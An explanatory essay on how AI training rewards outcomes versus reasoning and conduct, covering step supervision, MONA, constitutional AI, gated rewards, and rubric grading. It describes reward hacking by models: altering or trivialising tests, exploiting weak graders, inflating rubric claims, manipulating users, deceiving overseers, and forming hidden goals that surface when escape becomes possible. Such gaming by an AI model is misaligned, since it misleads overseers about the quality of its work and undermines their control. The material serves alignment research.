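Averaging removes only errors that vary at random from run to run. If a verifier accepts altered tests every time, more runs make the reward for altering them more consistent. Averaging also tends to miss rare disasters. If an agent has a habit that saves a little time on every run but destroys valuable data once in a million runs, the habit would most likely look harmless in 100,000 training runs. A judge reading the record could object to the habit before anything went wrong.

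### Tasks without a timely result

For many tasks, developers cannmeasure the result before training has to move on. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Even a delay of minutes can matter when training needs millions of scores. Guo and colleagues did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. On a benchmark of real software repairs, DeepSeek's R1 solved 49.2% of the problems, compared with 42.0% for the company's earlier general model, a much smaller gain than in mathematics.

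Supporters treat slow checks as an engineering problem. Guo and colleagues proposed running evaluations in parallel with training, so that training doesn't have to pause for each score. They found that a language model could reliably check short answers against a known correct one when a simple rule could not. They expect reinforcement learning to eventually solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard the task is for people.

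That forecast does not cover tasks for which nobody can build a good verifier. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, give the example of research reports, which people value for insight and critical analysis. They also warn that when an agent searches the open web, outcome rewards may reinforce unsupported claims that happen to match the expected answer. For writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek trained mostly on examples, with only a short period of reinforcement learning.

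A reward model trained on people's preferences can still score every finished answer, but the score depends on a judge's taste, and the system being trained can learn to exploit the reward model. The argument that results can be checked easily and independently therefore applies best to tasks with a clear goal, such as passing hidden tests, and is much weaker for tasks like writing the letter to a bereaved person.

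### Outcome rewards in 2026

Outcome rewards have become the standard published method for training models to reason on tasks where a program can check the answer. Sang and colleagues describe outcome-driven reinforcement learning as the main force behind the newer generation of agents, which learn to plan and use tools through training instead of following a workflow written by developers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, teaches that step-level reward models are unnecessary when a task is checkable. It adds that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

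Researchers still publish new methods for scoring steps, including *VeriGate* and the work on noise-aware process rewards described earlier. Surveys and textbooks also cannot show how much AI companies use each kind of reward in their unpublished training. A model known for outcome rewards may have been trained with other kinds as well. R1-Zero came close to using outcome rewards alone, but R1, DeepSeek's model for general use, also learned from examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a model of human preferences. Its safety reward came from a classifier applied to the whole response, including the chain of thought.

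## The case for rewarding reasoning and conduct

Supporters of manner-based evaluation argue that it works where outcomes arrive too late to be useful. If a government wants an AI adviser to predict what a vaccination programme will do over thirty years, people can read the adviser's reasoning now and judge whether the evidence supports each step. Supporters also argue that a system has no outcome measure to game if its reward never depends on one. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, is the best-known statement of both arguments.

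### Judging in foresight

People often trust work before they see its results. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the sediment around them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds. They planned to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and to train the system on human demonstrations and feedback for the short tasks. Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. The system would clarify the question and search for studies. It would then check whether each study was a randomised trial, whether the participants resembled the person asking, and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It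 would discard the studies that failed these checks and combine the rest. A supervisor can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

Ought's safety argument starts from the premise that developers cannot specify an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they use substitutes that do not fully separate what is good from what seems good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the score, Ought expects a capable enough system to do that eventually. Judging steps by whether they make sense removes the reward for doing so.

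Stuhlmüller and Byun said almost none of their ideas were new and gave most of the credit to Jonathan Uesato and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed what he called approval-directed agents in the mid-2010s. In his thought experiment, a person named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

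When Hugh is mistaken, this differs from pursuing a goal. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, even if better ones exist. Christiano accepted that Arthur's decisions could be no better than the weaker player's, but he expected milder failures in return. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. Hugh also needs to judge only the actions in front of him, not the whole future, so developers could start with a weak agent and a human overseer and strengthen both together.

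Hugh's ratings still have to show how much better one action is than another. Christiano imagines that Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse but thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge at −100 and the detour at 0.95, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −0.01 and Arthur takes the detour.

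### Two early experiments in mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of their model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They gave a second version five worked examples, had it generate its own solutions, and trained it on those that reached the right answer.

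The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one bad step in the solution. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | How one solution was selected | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
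|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating full solutions | Reward model trained on step marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating full solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model rewarded for answers more often reached correct ones through faulty reasoning. In one solution, it correctly calculated by multiplication that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

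The reasoning figures are noisy because each rests on 200 problems and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% figure would be 4.8% and 18.0%.

A less expected finding was that the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step marks 85% of the time, but with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the imitating model further against this reward model, reasoning error was 3.4%, close to the 3.8% they got with a reward model trained on step marks. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains bad conduct can help, as when manipulating users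 raises their reported satisfaction.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more human labelling. Labellers supplied about 800,000 step labels, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the study by Uesato and colleagues. The labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since each of these had to contain a mistake that the model had failed to detect. They estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

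The finished reward model estimates the probability p_t that step t is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

$$S(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

A solution with ten steps at 0.98 scores about 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25.

For each of 500 test problems from the MATH dataset, a separate model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The step-trained reward model's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems. It beat both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for the majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also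 ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of label, and step labels again produced the better reward model.

Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. It cautioned that nobody knew how far the result would extend.

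But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on step scores would learn to reason well or learn to write steps that score well. They also counted a choice as successful if the final answer was right, so their results show that judging steps helps to find right answers, but not that the chosen solutions were better reasoned.

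### What later work changed

Both experiments are now dated, partly because people no longer have to supply the step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how researchers turned to sampled continuations and tree search for labels. It takes its own labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs in ordinary language. Labels from continuations measure eventual success, so much of what researchers have called process supervision since 2023 is outcome-based evaluation applied step by step.

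Step-scoring models were also less robust than the 2023 results suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports findings that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than language models that criticise a solution step by step.

Lightman and colleagues attributed their success to credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong. Jia and colleagues' theorem weakens this as a general explanation, and the success of DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggests that strong mathematical performance does not require step rewards. But both results concern success rather than the validity of the steps, so neither challenges the other 2022 finding that rewarding answers can leave the reasoning faulty.

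Small models may still gain from step rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. They compared the standard outcome reward with a process reward, which was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The researchers mixed the two with a weight λ:

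$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

| Weight on steps (λ) | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the reasoning steps raised the share of right answers by about ten percentage points compared with rewarding only the final answer. Palandye and colleagues also claim in their abstract that it made the reasoning more valid and kept it closer to the reference in length, but their own measurements contradict this. Only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were valid, against 40% for the answer-rewarded model, and their length differed from the reference by about 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6. The step-rewarded model sometimes duplicated steps and contradicted itself, and the researchers suggest that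 rewarding each correct step encourages too many of them.

A sample of 45 problems is too small to be conclusive, and this reward checked for agreement with one known solution, which is a crude way to judge reasoning. Still, the result shows that rewarding steps can increase the number of right answers while the reasoning as a whole gets worse. In this sample, a small reward for the final answer was enough to reverse that decline.

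### Approval without feedback from results

An agent on a long task may have many chances to influence how anyone scores its later steps, while a model solving a school mathematics problem has little chance to do so. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method developed at Google DeepMind to address this, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a high score depends on at least two steps that would not have been enough separately.

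Under MONA, an overseer scores each of the agent's actions by its immediate quality plus a forecast of how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without observing what the action leads to. Training adjusts the agent's tendency to take that action using only this score, so rewards from later actions don't count toward earlier ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i that maximises

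$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big]$$

where r_i is the reward for the current action, the sum covers all later rewards, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to work toward distant results, but only through plans whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

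An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it could raise the reward that training maximises. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Under MONA, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but it gains nothing by preparing a deception for later.

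The guarantee depends on keeping observed results out of the approval. This rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps, including scores based on how continuations from a step turn out. But the method allows the overseer to be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects.

In one of their experiments, a language model received a programming problem in ordinary language and wrote test cases for it. It earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how the program did on those tests. If the task is to report whether a number is prime, the model could test only 4, 6, 8 and 9. These tests are all correct, but a program that always answers "not prime" passes them. The rewards in the table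 are illustrative, with γ equal to 1.

| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit to test-writing, ordinary training | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Credit to test-writing, MONA without approval | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training makes easy tests more likely because the reward for the program is also credited to the tests. Under MONA, easy and varied tests earn the same reward unless the overseer prefers one, so an overseer who approves of good coverage can make varied tests more likely.

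In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests with trivial solutions. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower on the measured reward but much better on the held-back tests. These results are averages over ten runs of each method. A developer who could see only the measured reward would have concluded that MONA hurt performance and might have discarded the better model.

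In this experiment, cutting the link from later rewards to earlier actions prevented the hack. Scoring each step separately was not enough, because the ordinary method already did that and still produced the hack. In further experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy forecasts from the overseer could work well, and that multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes.

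MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step, such as an answer that flatters the user's beliefs. It can also make the agent less capable, because the agent will not learn excellent strategies whose value no overseer can recognize. AlphaGo's move 37 might have been one of them. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They did not recommend it for the systems that existed then, whose risks they considered limited.

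### Training on written principles

An overseer who approves or disapproves of conduct needs a standard, and AI companies increasingly write theirs down. Farquhar and colleagues mention constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, as one possible source of approval. A model first criticises and revises its own responses according to a list of principles. An AI grader then uses the same principles to compare pairs of responses, and its preferences supply the reward for further training.

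The new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly describes values and explains the reasons for them, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Claude models use the document to produce training material, including conversations to which it applies, responses that fit it and rankings of possible responses. Graders have to interpret explained values more than they would the itemised rules of figure skating, so the values are harder to satisfy mechanically but also harder to apply consistently.

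OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in December 2024, teaches a model to reason about written safety policies. In the first stage, a model is given the relevant policy and writes a chain of thought that refers to it, followed by an answer. An AI grader that also has the policy discards poor examples, judging them partly by their reasoning. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader that is given the policy and the answer but not the chain of thought. OpenAI withheld the chain of thought to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

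### Weak systems and hidden goals

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) examines a version of the idea that he learned from the writer Holden Karnofsky. In this version, the AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step. A person sometimes audits the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses only the auditor's verdict. Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem with training on results, which would reinforce a small act of deception or power-seeking if it improved the result and nobody noticed.

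Byrnes's stronger objection is that such a system may be too weak to do anything important. Because it has no stake in the project's success, the audit has to both reject bad steps and identify the step that advances the project among thousands or millions that look much like it. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. That may be an excellent question, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the design so far to recognise this. Byrnes thinks a thorough enough audit could amount to redoing much of the project.

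Requests for information are especially hard to judge. An AI may propose buying a $225 laser safety standard and report that it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training will favour requests that look useful to the auditor, which may not be the ones that would resolve the AI's uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA may make agents less capable, but expect that they could still be strongly superhuman. Overseers can spend much more time evaluating an action during training than the agent spends on it, and the agent can explain why the action is a good idea, although this also makes it easier for the agent to mislead them. Their finding that noisy approval can work well also counts against the strongest form of the objection. But their experiments with language models had only two steps, and their longer experiments used a simple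 grid world. These experiments do not test Byrnes's concern, which is about projects in which knowledge builds up over months.

Byrnes also doubts that rewarding approved steps would keep an AI from forming goals about outcomes. The AI may think for hours before it proposes a step. Training rewards whatever thinking leads to a proposal the auditor likes, including planning, inventing strategies and predicting the auditor. Since auditors care about what will happen, an AI that predicts them well has to anticipate the future, and Byrnes expects it to acquire preferences about the future too. Training strengthens those preferences as long as they lead to proposals that auditors like. They might diverge from the auditors' wishes only in a new situation, such as an opportunity to escape control, when it would be too late to correct them.

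Karnofsky replies, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that this seems noticeably less likely than the problem that arises when training directly reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. The two disagree about how much risk remains once that direct reinforcement is removed. Byrnes wants methods for inspecting the AI's internals and shaping its motives. In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, he argues that a reward based only on outward behaviour cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. That applies to both judges of conduct and verifiers of results, since both see only what the system shows them. Byrnes adds that his 2023 argument assumes a future kind of AI that learns somewhat like the human brain, and that it might not hold for language models.

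### Spending the effort on outcomes

One commenter on Ought's post argued that limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify outcomes better. The commenter reasoned that someone who knows which outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. The commenter added that it is probably also easier to generate difficult inputs automatically for a learned system and train against them. Another commenter doubted that a system made of understandable steps would stay that way, because its owners would face strong pressure to optimise the whole for the final result. Ought had conceded much of this. Systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

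Uesato and colleagues reply that, as a rule of thumb, developers should give feedback on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and on the process elsewhere. For a computer chip, developers can measure power consumption and area, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. But improving a measure protects only against the abuses that people can detect. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction might gradually shift their preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy, and it is unclear what measurement would reveal this. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it.

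The test-writing experiment is consistent with both positions. Farquhar and colleagues had high-quality tests in reserve, and a developer with such tests could have rewarded the model for passing them. The commenter's advice is sound for any task where people have the resources and knowledge to write those tests. MONA is meant for tasks where they don't, and where the developer can rely only on the overseer's forecast.

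## The case for rewarding results within rules of conduct

Many tasks have a usable test of success and a few known ways to cheat it. For these, a developer can reward the result only when the system reached it by permitted means, just as football disallows a goal scored through a foul. Supporters want to keep the main advantage of outcome rewards, which is that the judge doesn't have to grade how good the system's methods were. The judge only has to decide whether the system broke a rule. AlphaGo's move 37 looked strange but was legal, so it would not have lost any reward under such a scheme.

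Developers can also add marks for manner to the marks for the result. Ski jumping has long scored style and distance this way, which means a jumper can make up for poor style with a longer jump.

### Marks for style in ski jumping

Every ski jumping hill has a K-point, a set distance near the place where the slope begins to flatten. Berkutschi, a ski jumping website, explains that a jumper who lands on it earns 60 points. On a hill with its K-point at 120 metres, each metre beyond adds 1.8 points and each metre short takes 1.8 away. Five judges also mark the jump for style from 0 to 20. As Team GB describes it, the highest and lowest marks drop out, which leaves a maximum of 60. NBC Olympics' *How is ski jumping scored?* lists power, boldness, precision, fluidity and control among the qualities of a perfect jump. Leaving aside adjustments for wind and for the starting position, the score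 is

$$S = 60 + 1.8\,(d-120) + m$$

where d is the distance in metres and m is the sum of the three remaining marks.

Suppose one jumper lands at 130 metres and the judges give 17, 17, 17, 18 and 18. The distance is worth 78 points and the style 52, for a total of 130. A second jumper lands at 127 metres with marks of 19, 19, 19, 20 and 20. This jumper gets 72.6 points for distance and 58 for style, and wins with 130.6. Each style point is worth about 56 centimetres of distance. Such trades have decided real contests. At the 1936 Winter Olympics, Sven Eriksson landed two jumps of 76 metres but finished second to Birger Ruud, who jumped 75 and 74.5.

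A jumper can make up for an untidy landing with extra distance, but ski jumping also has fouls that no distance can offset. FIS, the sport's governing body, can disqualify a jumper if a check after the jump finds a banned fluorinated wax on the skis.

### Adding marks or withholding them

The same choice arises for the coding agent's four runs, described earlier. An additive score with weight w on manner is

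$$R = (1-w)\times\text{outcome} + w\times\text{manner}$$

A gated score gives credit for the outcome only if the agent's conduct passes. The table gives both, along with a version of the gate that also subtracts 1 when the judge detects a violation. The only rule here is that the agent must not weaken the tests.

| Run | Added, w = 0.2 | Added, w = 0.6 | Gate | Gate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
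| A: fixes the bug | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| B: alters the tests | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0 | −1 |
| C: sound work, unrelated fault | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| D: guesses and fails | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Under the additive score, B earns 1 − 0.9w and C earns 0.9w, so altering the tests scores higher than failing honestly whenever w is below about 0.56. The four scores average 0.5 whatever the weight, so training also makes runs like B more common below this threshold and less common above it. A developer who gives manner a fifth of the weight therefore still reinforces cheating. Raising w above 0.56 reverses this, but then the system gains more by raising the judge's rating of its manner from poor to good than by passing the tests.

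The gate removes B's reward at any setting. C also gets no reward, because it did not succeed. After rewards are standardised within the group, A gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training discourages C's careful diagnosis as much as B's altered tests. With the penalty instead, A gets +1.41, B gets −1.41, and C and D get 0. Training then discourages cheating without discouraging honest failure, though it still treats C and D alike.

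### When breaking the rules pays

A gate works only if the judge notices violations. Suppose the judge misses a violation with probability q, and a missed violation earns the full reward of 1. Honest work always passes the gate and succeeds with probability p. The average reward is then q for violating the rules and p for honest work, so violating the rules earns more whenever q exceeds p.

If each caught violation also costs F, the average reward for violating falls to q − (1 − q)F. Honest work does better when

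$$F > \frac{q-p}{1-q}$$

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.2, a penalty above about 0.14 is enough. This threshold rises quickly when the task gets harder or the judge gets worse.

| Violations missed (q) | Honest success (p) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 7 |

Low values of p are common in training. *VeriGate* reports that before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and on 82.9% of those in a harder collection. On such problems, cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work unless there is a penalty, even if the judge rarely misses a violation.

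Large penalties can discourage honest attempts if the judge sometimes flags them by mistake. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.2, if the judge wrongly flags 10% of honest runs and the developer penalises those too, the penalty needed rises from 0.14 to 0.2. If the penalty exceeds 1.8, the average reward for an honest attempt is negative, so an agent does better by doing nothing, which is never flagged. If the judge misses 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs, it flags both at the same rate, so no penalty helps.

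The calculation also treats q as fixed, which makes the scheme look better than it is. Training makes the violations that escape notice more common, so a judge's miss rate measured at the start can be much too low by the end. When developers can foresee a violation, it is better to make it impossible. For example, if an agent cannot write to the test files, nobody has to judge whether it altered them.

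### Step scores where every attempt fails

A gate leaves a group of honest failures with nothing to distinguish them. VeriGate, a training method for mathematics, brings in step scores for exactly this case. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only the final answers. If all are wrong, a process reward model scores the steps, and each step receives the sum of its own score and those of the steps after it:

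$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here r is the score of one step, i and j number the solution and the step, and S_i is the number of steps in solution i. The training software compares each solution's sum with the group's average. If no solution in the group succeeds, sound work such as run C could therefore earn more than a guess such as run D.

The averages below, calculated from the published results for the smaller of two models, cover six mathematics benchmarks.

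| What training rewarded | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Step scores only, multiplied together | 10.0% |
| Multiplied step scores, only where every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's summed step scores on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit came from restricting when the step scores applied. Using them on every problem did worse than ignoring them. The researchers also tried adding a weighted outcome reward to the step scores on every problem, but raising the weight did not consistently improve results.

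In its abstract, *VeriGate* claims improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for a larger one. These figures match the average of the percentage gains on each benchmark, which exaggerates small changes from a low base. For example, the larger model went from two right answers to three on one 30-problem competition, which counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. An improved outcome-only method reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so VeriGate led the best alternative without step scores by just over one point.

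The experiment gives clearer evidence about exploitation. A model trained only on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two reward models. The first model had apparently learned to produce steps that scored well only with the reward model it was trained on.

VeriGate, however, sets no rules of conduct. When the eight answers include both right and wrong ones, a right answer reached by bad reasoning earns the full reward. The results support giving a reliable verifier precedence over a learned judge of reasoning steps, but they come only from mathematics, where such verifiers exist.

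### Scoring against a rubric

Where no verifier exists, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI grader decides which criteria a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned these verdicts into a reward by taking a weighted average:

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

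where c_j is 1 if the response ŷ to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. A rubric can mix results with manner, since one criterion may ask for the correct answer and another for a clear explanation.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the whole deficit at once is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. In the experiments, an essential criterion had weight 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and a "pitfall", a mistake to avoid, 0.9. A response that applied the formula correctly, used the patient's data and recommended the full 780 units would fail the criterion on safe dosing but still score 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 0.32. A gate on the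 safe dose would reduce its reward to zero.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Their best method showed the grader the rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of using the weighted average. Compared with having the grader rate each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, this method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both training and evaluation. The multiple-choice result does not have this problem.

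The pitfall criteria, which come closest to rules against bad conduct, had no measurable effect. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, the model scored 37.2% both with and without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the AI-written pitfalls may have been too vague, since writing good ones requires anticipating how the model will go wrong.

### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of such gains remains under better graders. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger AI grader, and had three leading models from different companies check the grades. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had started to credit and measured the weighted share that all three checkers rejected.

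With the weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These percentages are calculated from the credits given, so they differ from q in the earlier calculation, which is based on the violations committed. They do show that the weaker grader's errors made up a growing share of what training rewarded.

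The graders tended to err in three ways. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, inferred content that the response never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The first error is easy to make with the bicarbonate rubric, where one criterion requires the response to show the full calculation and then note the reduced dose. A grader who gives credit for the calculation alone raises the dangerous answer's score from 0.32 to 0.45.

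A stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. In the medical experiment that used one, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and only 8.6% to getting facts right or leaving something out. They caution that the link between this weighting and the score changes is a correlation, and that the checkers are themselves AI models.

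Other papers from 2026 describe cruder tricks and possible remedies. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its responses met the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation. The researchers regraded such responses with a grader that had to quote supporting text. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes two graders much like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, one for training and a stronger one for measuring the gap. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to leave out a random subset of the criteria at every training step. *RubricArmor* itself repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader to see when a model began to exploit them.

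Rubrics seem to work better alongside a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment that used verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone.

### Paying for what is measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Suppose a builder divides attention between speed, t₁, and quality, t₂, and that only the total is tiring. If the pay rates are α₁ and α₂, the builder chooses the division that maximises

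$$\alpha_1 t_1+\alpha_2 t_2-C(t_1+t_2)$$

where C is the cost of effort. All the attention goes to whichever task pays more. If nobody can measure quality, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for speed takes all the attention away from quality. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can then be better than a bonus, provided the worker will make some effort without one. They applied the argument to schools, where paying teachers for test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

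The rubric experiments fit this pattern, since they rewarded completeness heavily and conciseness not at all. But the mechanism is partly different. A builder neglects quality because attention is limited, whereas the trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Training also has no exact counterpart to a fixed wage, because a model that gets no reward keeps the habits it learned earlier. The nearest equivalent is to use a doubtful reward sparingly, as DeepSeek did when it used its preference model only in the last 400 training steps.

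Holmström and Milgrom also explained why employers restrict what workers may do. When an employer cannot pay directly for important work, forbidding competing activities makes that work more attractive. This supports rules of conduct, especially those that are easy to enforce, such as denying an agent access to the tests.

### Holding people to account

Psychologists have compared people who expect to justify how they decided with people who expect to answer for the results. Early experiments mostly favoured accountability for process. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) asked participants how much more to spend on a product that was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided were less inclined to keep putting money into the product.

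In a longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more usefully. Those accountable for both made better forecasts than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group. The tournament supplied repeated, reliable results, and outcome rewards also work best in AI training when such results are available.

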